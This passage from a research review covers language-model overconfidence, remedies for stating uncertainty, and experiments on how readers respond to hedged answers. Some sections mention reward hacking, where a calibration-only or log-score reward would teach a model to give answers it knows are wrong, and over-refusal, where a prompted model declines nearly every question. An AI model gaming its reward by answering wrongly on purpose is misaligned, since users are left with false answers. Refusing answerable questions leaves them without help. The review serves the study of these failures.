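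The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' internal signals contained information about whether a question had an answer. But the margin was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

A language model processes text in layers, and each part of a layer adds to a running total that determines the next word. This let Nguyen and colleagues calculate how much each part raised or lowered the margin. They also attached a dial to each part, trained the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and applied pressure to turn every dial up or down. They call the parts whose dials resisted the pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of the model.

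The parts of the models that favoured answering tended to come before those that favoured declining. When the models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, the parts' combined effect kept moving towards an answer until about 90% of the way through the layers. The push towards declining then came too late or was too weak. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models sometimes answer despite having signals that they shouldn't, and describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

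Several of their results don't fit this account as well. The models also wrongly declined 32% of the answerable questions, so they were not biased towards answering overall in these tests. They had an imperfect signal and made mistakes in both directions. When the researchers strengthened the parts that favoured declining, they mostly exchanged one error for the other. Wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongly declined answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

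Surprisingly, removing the parts that favoured answering made the model answer more often. It changed 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. "Favoured answering" is a loose description of these parts. The method selected them because they added more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so they help the model tell the two apart.

A small classifier that read the individual parts decided when to answer more accurately than the model did. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model evidently loses some useful information about whether to answer when it adds the parts together.

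The study covers only questions that have no answer or leave out information needed to answer them, so it doesn't explain why a model gives the wrong year for an event when it could have known the right one. It looks at whether a model answers or declines, so a hedged answer that starts like an ordinary one would count as answering. The researchers repeated the classifier test on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but leading commercial models are probably much larger.

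All the models had been through post-training, so the results can't show which stage of training produced the pattern. Running the same analysis on a base model and the chatbot built from it would help. If the early push towards answering were just as strong in the base model, pretraining would be the more likely source. If it appeared only in the chatbot, that would point to human feedback or to rewards for right answers.

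## Training and prompting models to state their uncertainty

Developers can try to correct overconfidence by improving the prompt, editing the finished answer, adjusting the model's activations while it writes, or training it further. The choice depends largely on their access to the model. A company that uses a commercial chatbot can usually change only the prompt and the finished answer, while a company running an open-weight model can use all four methods.

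| Remedy | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only | Testing the wording |
| Rewriting | Text only | Repeated answers, an editing model and some answers already marked right or wrong |
| Changing activations | Activations | Finding the pattern that controls hedging |
| Training | The model's weights | Hundreds or thousands of training questions, and computing time |

### Prompts that ask the model to reflect

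A short request to hedge improves faithfulness (how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence) only modestly. *MetaFaith* also reports results for twelve more elaborate prompts on five models and three sets of factual questions. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning did best overall, raising GPT-4o mini's average score from 0.57 to 0.65. Examples without the reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.55, and asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to adopt certain personality traits lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.55.

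*MetaFaith* uses one language model to write instructions for another. The first model receives a "master prompt" to base the instructions on metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). These instructions tell the second model to reflect on how sure it is and to express any doubt in its answer. A developer can use the same instructions for every subject without training the model. Across 14 models and ten sets of questions, the instructions raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons.

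The 61% figure is the best case. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues later tested these prompts on two small models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). For Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.67, but accuracy fell from 31% to 28%. For Qwen3-8B, faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.63, and accuracy fell from 55% to 51%. Larger models still scored only moderately on faithfulness with these prompts, at 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

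Llama's gain of 0.07 is hard to interpret because its ten starting scores are identical to those in *MetaFaith*'s main results, which came from an older version of the measure and from the best of several short prompts. The true improvement over an ordinary prompt could be larger or smaller.

### Announcing a reward for "I don't know"

*I-CALM* describes a prompt that gives the model a reason to decline to answer. The prompt asks for a confidence rating with each answer and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also says that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. These points exist only in the prompt, and the method involves no training. If an answer has a chance p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. This is less than the 0.4 points for declining when p is below 70%.

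A model can easily lower its error rate by refusing most questions, so the study included a second stage. Whenever a model declined to answer, it had to give its best guess anyway. These guesses show how many refusals prevented a mistake and how many withheld a right answer.

*I-CALM* compared its prompt with two simpler methods on PopQA's questions about obscure people and things. One was a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The other kept the answers with the highest stated confidence, with the cut-off set to keep as many answers as the *I-CALM* prompt did.

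| Model and method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Mistakes withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain instruction | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, *I-CALM* | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain instruction | 70% | 33% | 47% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cut-off | 71% | 33% | 48% | 85% |
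| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, *I-CALM* | 71% | 32% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence cut-off | 45% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B, *I-CALM* | 45% | 52% | 69% | 81% |

The plain instruction made Llama refuse nearly every question. This gave Llama its lowest share of wrong answers under any method, but made the model useless.

*I-CALM* measures how well a model's refusals match its mistakes by adding the last two columns and subtracting 1. A model that refused at random would score 0. On this measure, the prompt beat the confidence cut-off by an average of 28.7%, but nearly all of that advantage came from Llama, a small model from 2024. The prompt did 16% better than the cut-off on Gemini and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini. A developer who already collects confidence ratings may do just as well by applying a cut-off in ordinary code.

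The models also didn't use the announced points to work out whether answering was worthwhile. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time, so they earned an average of 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 for declining. The other two models' answers also earned less than 0.4 on average, so all three models would have scored higher by declining every question. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%, but the model still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before, even though no answer could earn more than 1 point. Announced rewards seem to make models more cautious in general, which fits the earlier finding that models ignore penalties when deciding whether to answer.

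With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. Removing the payoffs raised this to 76%, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Removing the principles raised it to 68%, with 42% of the answers wrong. Removing the request for a confidence rating lowered it to 25%, and the model's refusals matched its mistakes less well. Asking for a confidence rating apparently helps a model identify which questions it can answer.

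### Rewriting the finished answer

A developer can also let the model answer normally and correct the wording afterwards. Yeh and colleagues built their list of hedges, described earlier, for this purpose. Their procedure, in the version that worked best, has four steps:

1. Sample 20 answers, group them by meaning and take one from the largest group.
2. Use that group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.
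3. Correct the confidence with a formula fitted to questions with known answers.
4. Find five hedges that suit the corrected figure, and have a second model edit the answer using them as a guide.

The correction in step 3 is called Platt scaling. If c is the original confidence and σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1:

corrected confidence = σ(w × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b)

The developer chooses the w and b that best fit the marked answers. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, for example, a confidence of 0.95 would become 0.73 and a confidence of 0.60 would become 0.43. "He died in 1912" would then become "He probably died in 1912".

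Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models, using 30% of each question set to fit the correction and the rest to test it. The calibration error of the wording fell by an average of 50% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), 59% on a reading test and 45% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The rewrites also did better than asking the model to hedge. The procedure keeps the original answer, so it shouldn't change accuracy or coverage unless the editing model makes a mistake. Its main drawback is having to generate the 20 samples.

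A correction fitted on one subject can be much less effective on another. The formula from the reading test reduced the error on MMLU by only 30%, with large differences between models. The formula from TruthfulQA reduced it by 62%, more than MMLU's own formula did. Yeh and colleagues explain that the models' overconfidence on some question sets was too slight to fit a good correction, so a stronger correction in the same direction worked better. By that logic, a formula learned on questions where a model is overconfident would increase the error on a subject where it already hedges too much.

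The main weakness of the evidence is that no people read the rewritten answers. Three small language models rated how confident each answer sounded, and the same three had scored the list of hedges. The gains therefore show that the procedure can produce wording these models rate at the intended confidence. Platt scaling also can't change how answers rank by confidence when w is positive. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, that answer will still get the most confident wording available.

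### Changing the activations

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single linear feature, which is a direction in the model's activations, controls how uncertain a model sounds. Adding this direction to the activations makes the wording more doubtful, and subtracting it makes the wording more assertive.

This direction controls the model's tone, which doesn't necessarily match its knowledge. How uncertain the models sounded correlated only moderately with their semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of their answers varies across repeats of the same question. The gap between the two predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. An answer is especially suspect if it sounds certain but the model gives a different one on every run.

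Ji and colleagues then adjusted the direction while the models wrote short answers. This reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% on average, so if 20 out of 100 answers had been confidently wrong, about 14 would remain.

The other six answers may still be wrong. A wrong answer no longer counts as a confident hallucination once it is hedged, so hedging a random 30% of all answers would produce the same reduction. Judging the reduction therefore requires knowing how many right answers were hedged too. Since the direction affects only tone, a developer should decide how far to push each answer using an estimate of its uncertainty, such as semantic entropy. Pushing every answer by the same amount would only make the model sound more doubtful in general.

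The technique needs access to activations. Liu and colleagues point out that it also depends on probes chosen in advance, which makes it harder to extend to new settings.

### Fine-tuning on examples of hedging

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on maths questions, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model learned to predict its confidence from a question and an answer, with its measured accuracy as the target. If it got 60% of a certain kind of problem right, the target for those problems would be 60%. This showed that a model could learn to state useful probabilities in words. But a model trained this way may learn which kinds of question are hard for it without learning which of its answers to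 those questions are wrong.

Later work applied fine-tuning to ordinary hedges. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method from Eikema and colleagues, trains a model on answers that express its uncertainty in fixed sentence patterns. When Liu and colleagues tried it, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but its accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy stayed at 31%. The trained models also repeated the same phrases, and their wording still matched their confidence poorly when that confidence was low, which is when readers most need a warning.

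In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on how a listener would react to an answer. One model answers a trivia question, and a second, playing the listener, decides whether to accept the answer based on how it sounds. The outcome is good if the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The researchers turned the results into pairs of better and worse replies and trained Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B to prefer the better ones. The advantage over fixed patterns is that the training covers everything that affects the listener, including tone and irrelevant detail, without prescribing any particular hedge.

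After training, the models' confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, and the models declined to answer more often. Training on trivia alone also made them much more truthful on TruthfulQA. Some of that gain may come from the extra refusals, because the original TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful. The listener is also a language model, and the tests of automatic graders showed that such models can treat hedged answers oddly.

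### A reward for calibration

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states its confidence, that number has no effect on the reward, so training gives it no reason to be accurate. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

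A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes any difference between q and p. It is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so stating q = p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

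Suppose the little-known composer from earlier sections has a 70% chance of having died in 1912 and a 20% chance of having died in 1913. This table shows the expected reward for four replies, including a deliberately absurd one:

| Reply | Correctness alone | Brier penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912, 70% sure" | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| "1912, 95% sure" | 0.70 | −0.27 | 0.43 |
| "1913, 20% sure" | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
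| "3000, 0% sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on correctness, the answer 1912 scores the same whether the stated confidence is honest or exaggerated. If it depends only on the calibration penalty, the absurd year scores best, because the model can be certain that year is wrong. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding only calibration could teach models to give answers they know are wrong. The combined reward ranks the replies in the right order.

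Not every scoring rule works in place of the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score is also best when the stated confidence is accurate, but its penalties have no upper limit. By the same calculation, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for the absurd year. The model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties will work if the reward for correctness is large enough.

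The combined reward teaches a model to state its confidence in a guess rather than withhold the guess, because even a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average. A developer who wants the model to abstain below some confidence threshold has to add that rule separately.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model had to reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. They tested the trained model on further HotpotQA questions and six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

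| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

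The model trained for correctness alone was wrong on 37% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The low error of 0.03 makes the result look better than it is, because a model that always stated 62% confidence would score about as well. The trained model's AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, shows that its confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but it still often gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one. On the other question sets, its stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 21 points. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

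Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the calibration-trained model had an error of 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

The method worked on maths too, where it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. To improve the model's analyses, the researchers then tried fine-tuning it on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before applying the method. Calibration improved again, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

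### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning mainly to improve faithfulness, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it repeats a claim. The model gives a confidence score after each sentence, and training compares that score with the model's consistency. Training also rewards right answers, calibration and correct formatting.

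The new part, which they call metacognitive feedback, asks the model to predict how well it has done. Suppose an answer has four sentences and three of the confidence scores are close to the measured ones, so the true result is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.25, the quality of its self-assessment is:

Z = 1 − (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.75

An exact prediction would give a Z of 1. The training uses GRPO, described earlier, which strengthens attempts that score above their group's average. When an attempt is more faithful than average, metacognitive feedback multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. An advantage of 0.20 becomes 0.35 with the poor prediction and 0.40 with the exact one. Less faithful attempts get no boost, so a model can't gain by accurately predicting that it will do badly.

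Once training is complete, a second model turns the scores into hedges. Changing the style for a different audience therefore doesn't require any retraining. Liu and colleagues trained four small models on 2,000 PopQA questions each and tested them on ten sets of questions. These are the results for the two largest, before the scores became words:

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
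|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The gains extended to maths and science, although all the training questions were about obscure facts. Turning the scores into words barely reduced faithfulness, which was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning over 95% of the time on average, finding them more varied, natural and helpful.

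The reported gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, where the ordinary method had made faithfulness slightly worse. Llama's gain was 9%, and its Brier score, which compares confidence with correctness, was worse with metacognitive feedback than without it. Llama's stated confidence matched the consistency of its answers more closely, but was no better at showing which answers were wrong.

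It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from self-assessment. Multiplying by 1 + Z gives faithfulness more weight whenever an attempt is above average, even if the model's predictions carry no information. Training with a fixed multiplier instead of 1 + Z would separate the two effects. The choice of training questions also mattered a lot. The main results used the questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen's faithfulness still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

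### Training the model or training a checker

A developer who wants a model to withhold doubtful answers can either train it to say "I don't know" or leave it unchanged and train a second model to check its answers. Terven and colleagues compared these options in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B and the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes mistakes more heavily at higher confidence thresholds.

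For the checker, they had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each and marked the 8,000 answers. A copy of the model then learned to predict the marks. For the other approach, they trained the model itself with reinforcement learning on 504 questions, in four variants that differed in how they grouped the attempts and varied the threshold. The results below are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%:

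| Method | Points per 100 trivia questions | Points per 100 NQ-Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold in the prompt | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Original model's own confidence, adjusted | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained checker | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Declining every question | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning was far better than prompting. On the trivia questions, its best variant scored lower than a simple filter based on the original model's confidence. It scored slightly higher than the filter on NQ-Open, but every method there did worse than declining every question. Reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that none of the differences between the four variants was reliable. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took about 24 hours in total, while the three checkers together took less than two. The training data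 and methods also differed, so this compares practical options and is not a controlled test of the two ideas.

Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training compares a model's attempts with each other. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets three right. At a threshold of 65%, each right answer earns 0.35 and each wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, the figures are 0.15 and 0.85. A right answer scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one in both cases, so the training signal is the same whatever the threshold. The threshold matters only if at least one of the eight attempts is "I don't know", which seldom happens with a model that rarely declines to answer.

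The trained models did not seem to learn to use the threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions they answered by only about 2 percentage points, and the drop was about the same in a variant whose reward did not depend on the threshold.

Penalties still helped. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues trained a version of the model with a reward for right answers alone. It scored 16.7 points lower per 100 trivia questions than the version whose reward penalised mistakes. The penalties made the model more careful, but it didn't adjust its caution to the stakes.

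### Tests for the common failures

A remedy can improve its main score without making a model's hedges more useful. Developers can catch the most common failures with fairly simple tests:

| Failure | Why it can look like success | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging or declining everything | Confident mistakes become rare | Get a best guess for every question, and compare how often the model hedged or withheld right and wrong ones |
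| Copying a cautious style | The answers read like those of a careful expert | Compare the hedges with the model's confidence, measured from repeated answers |
| Losing calibration on new subjects | Scores on the training subject are excellent | Test on subjects that played no part in training, without adjusting anything |

For the first test, suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and hedges 50 of its answers. If the hedges fall on 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, they are no better than coin flips, because the model has hedged half of each group. If they fall on 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones, they are useful, because half of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 5 of the 50 unhedged ones.

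The test for copied style works best on questions that look alike. A model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure composer, even if it can answer correctly. A developer can collect questions that ask for dates in the lives of equally obscure composers, ask each one 20 times, and separate those where the model keeps giving the same date from those where the date changes. If the model hedges equally often in both groups, it has learned to hedge because of the subject.

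On new subjects, developers should check the ranking of answers and the threshold separately, because one can still work when the other doesn't. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' checker separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the original model, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. It still scored below zero there, because they had matched its probabilities to accuracy on trivia. If the ranking is still good but the probabilities are off, a few hundred marked answers from the new subject may be enough to adjust them. If the ranking is also poor, adjusting the probabilities won't help, and the developer needs a different signal or more training.

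## Testing how readers respond to hedged answers

Most tests of the remedies above scored the wording of answers, often with language models as judges. But a hedge is meant to change what the reader does. Someone who reads "He probably died in 1912" may check the date, take it as fact or stop using the chatbot, and only an experiment on people can show which of these happens.

### Designing the experiment

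In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see answers with or without a hedge. The question, the facts and the rest of the wording stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the hedge. The researchers also have to know which answers are wrong, because otherwise a hedge that made people reject every answer would look like a success.

Researchers usually measure reliance by whether a person's final answer matches the AI's. This overstates reliance, because people sometimes reach the same answer on their own. A comparison group that never sees the AI shows how often that happens. Researchers can also collect people's own answers first. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had 123 students answer 30 two-option questions and rate their confidence before the main trials. Collecting answers first works less well for facts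 that hardly anyone could guess.

A hedge succeeds if it lowers reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. These figures are invented:

| AI's answer | Rely on it, no hedge | Rely on it, hedged | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Wrong | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

This hedge passes the test, but whether it is worth using also depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. If 40 out of 100 are wrong, the hedge prevents 12 mistakes and makes people reject 6 right answers. If only 10 are wrong, it prevents 3 mistakes and makes people reject 9 right answers. With w as the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedge prevents more mistakes than it costs right answers when:

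w/(1 − w) > fall on right answers/fall on wrong answers

Here the ratio is 1/3, so w must be above 25%. A lower share is enough if rejecting a right answer only means someone has to do a quick search, while accepting a wrong one could do real harm.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an experiment on hedged answers with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

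One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
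| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges on all four measures. The impersonal group didn't differ significantly on any of them.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. It could still help by making people check. Participants reported searching the internet themselves on 34% of questions after a first-person hedge, compared with 23% when the answer had no hedge. Checking was worthwhile because the AI was right only half the time, while people who answered without the AI were right 74% of the time, and nearly all of them searched.

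Kim and colleagues then looked separately at the questions that the AI had answered rightly and wrongly. This table shows the share of participants' own answers that were correct:

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The questions were yes-or-no, so readers who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. Both hedges pass the test. The first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. By the formula above, it improves accuracy overall when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, so its threshold is about 43%.

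Those thresholds are very rough. Each participant saw about two hedged wrong answers, so there were fewer than 200 responses for each kind of hedge. A difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 8.4-point gain could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and describe it as exploratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, an experiment needs about 600 responses to wrong answers with each wording, and more if each person gives several.

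The hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people more suspicious of the rest, which would also explain why the first-person group was less willing to use the system. The comparison is approximate because these figures come from separate statistical models.

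Participants who saw the first-person hedge were more likely to attribute it to the AI's limits (21% against 7%). Those who saw the impersonal hedge more often thought that the sources conflicted or that the question was inherently hard (52% against 41%). This is another reason to distinguish gaps in the model's knowledge from questions that nobody has settled.

Microsoft now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

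### Learning what a model's hedges mean

Kim and colleagues didn't tell participants which answers were right, so participants couldn't learn whether the hedges were reliable. Zhou and colleagues made this possible in a 50-round game. In each round, players saw a question about an obscure capital city and an answer from an AI called Marvin. They could rely on the answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look it up later for no points. They then got feedback on their decision.

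Each of three groups of 25 people played a different version. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded certain when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers sounded certain but were wrong. In the underconfident version, five of the first 20 sounded doubtful but were right. The last 30 answers were calibrated in every version.

| Version | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
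|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Players of the calibrated version made good decisions 97% of the time overall. They soon learned to rely on nearly every certain answer and to look up nearly every doubtful one.

Overconfidence did more lasting damage than underconfidence. Someone who trusted Marvin's certain answers and looked up its doubtful ones would have been right in 15 of the first 20 rounds in either miscalibrated version. Players of the underconfident version did worse than that at first, but recovered almost completely once Marvin's wording became accurate. Players of the overconfident version made about four bad decisions in the last 30 rounds, compared with fewer than one in the underconfident version. They also relied on doubtful answers more often than people had in an earlier test without feedback (9% against 3%), although every doubtful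 answer in their version was wrong.

A likely explanation is that players lost a point when they trusted a wrong answer but only missed the chance to earn one when they looked up a right answer, so they had more reason to learn from the overconfident version's errors. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players to remove people who weren't taking the task seriously. That may also have removed some who found the hedges confusing, so the 97% is probably too high for people in general.

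### Longer answers and readers' confidence

The wording of a hedge competes with everything else in the answer, including its length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read AI answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers measured each model's own confidence from its token probabilities and compared how well the model and its readers separated right answers from wrong ones:

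| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that their ordinary explanations left out. Readers did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that overestimate comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were only 50% to 63% accurate, and people used to better results would naturally guess too high.

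A second experiment varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a close variant. Answers were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or only a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Each step up in stated confidence made readers more confident, whichever model had written the answer, and so did each step up in length. But readers of the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for readers of the bare statements.

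The longer explanations here also gave more reasons, so readers may have responded to the reasons rather than the length. Either way, adding a paragraph of explanation to a hedged answer may weaken the hedge's effect. Experiments on hedges should therefore keep length constant, and developers whose products give long answers should test hedges in long answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if hedges matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a model that hedged this way throughout, so none could learn that the hedges were informative. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' game, the benefit could be larger for people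 who learn this.

Doubt alone didn't make people more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the AI's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet and had only one alternative to the AI's answer. A hedge is more useful when the reader has a better way to find the answer, so it should point to a source or a simple check if there is one.

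### Labels and percentages beside the answer

A developer can also leave the answer's wording alone and show the model's confidence in a separate indicator. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these indicators through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more. They published the results in October 2026 but collected the data in the first half of 2025.

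The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A label such as "85% confident" could therefore make some readers check less than they should, even if the number is perfectly calibrated.

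In the survey, 96% of people reported checking a chatbot's answers at least some of the time. The most common ways were to search online and to look at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. People probably check less than they report. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on a source for about a third of the questions, but said they had used the sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links as using the sources.

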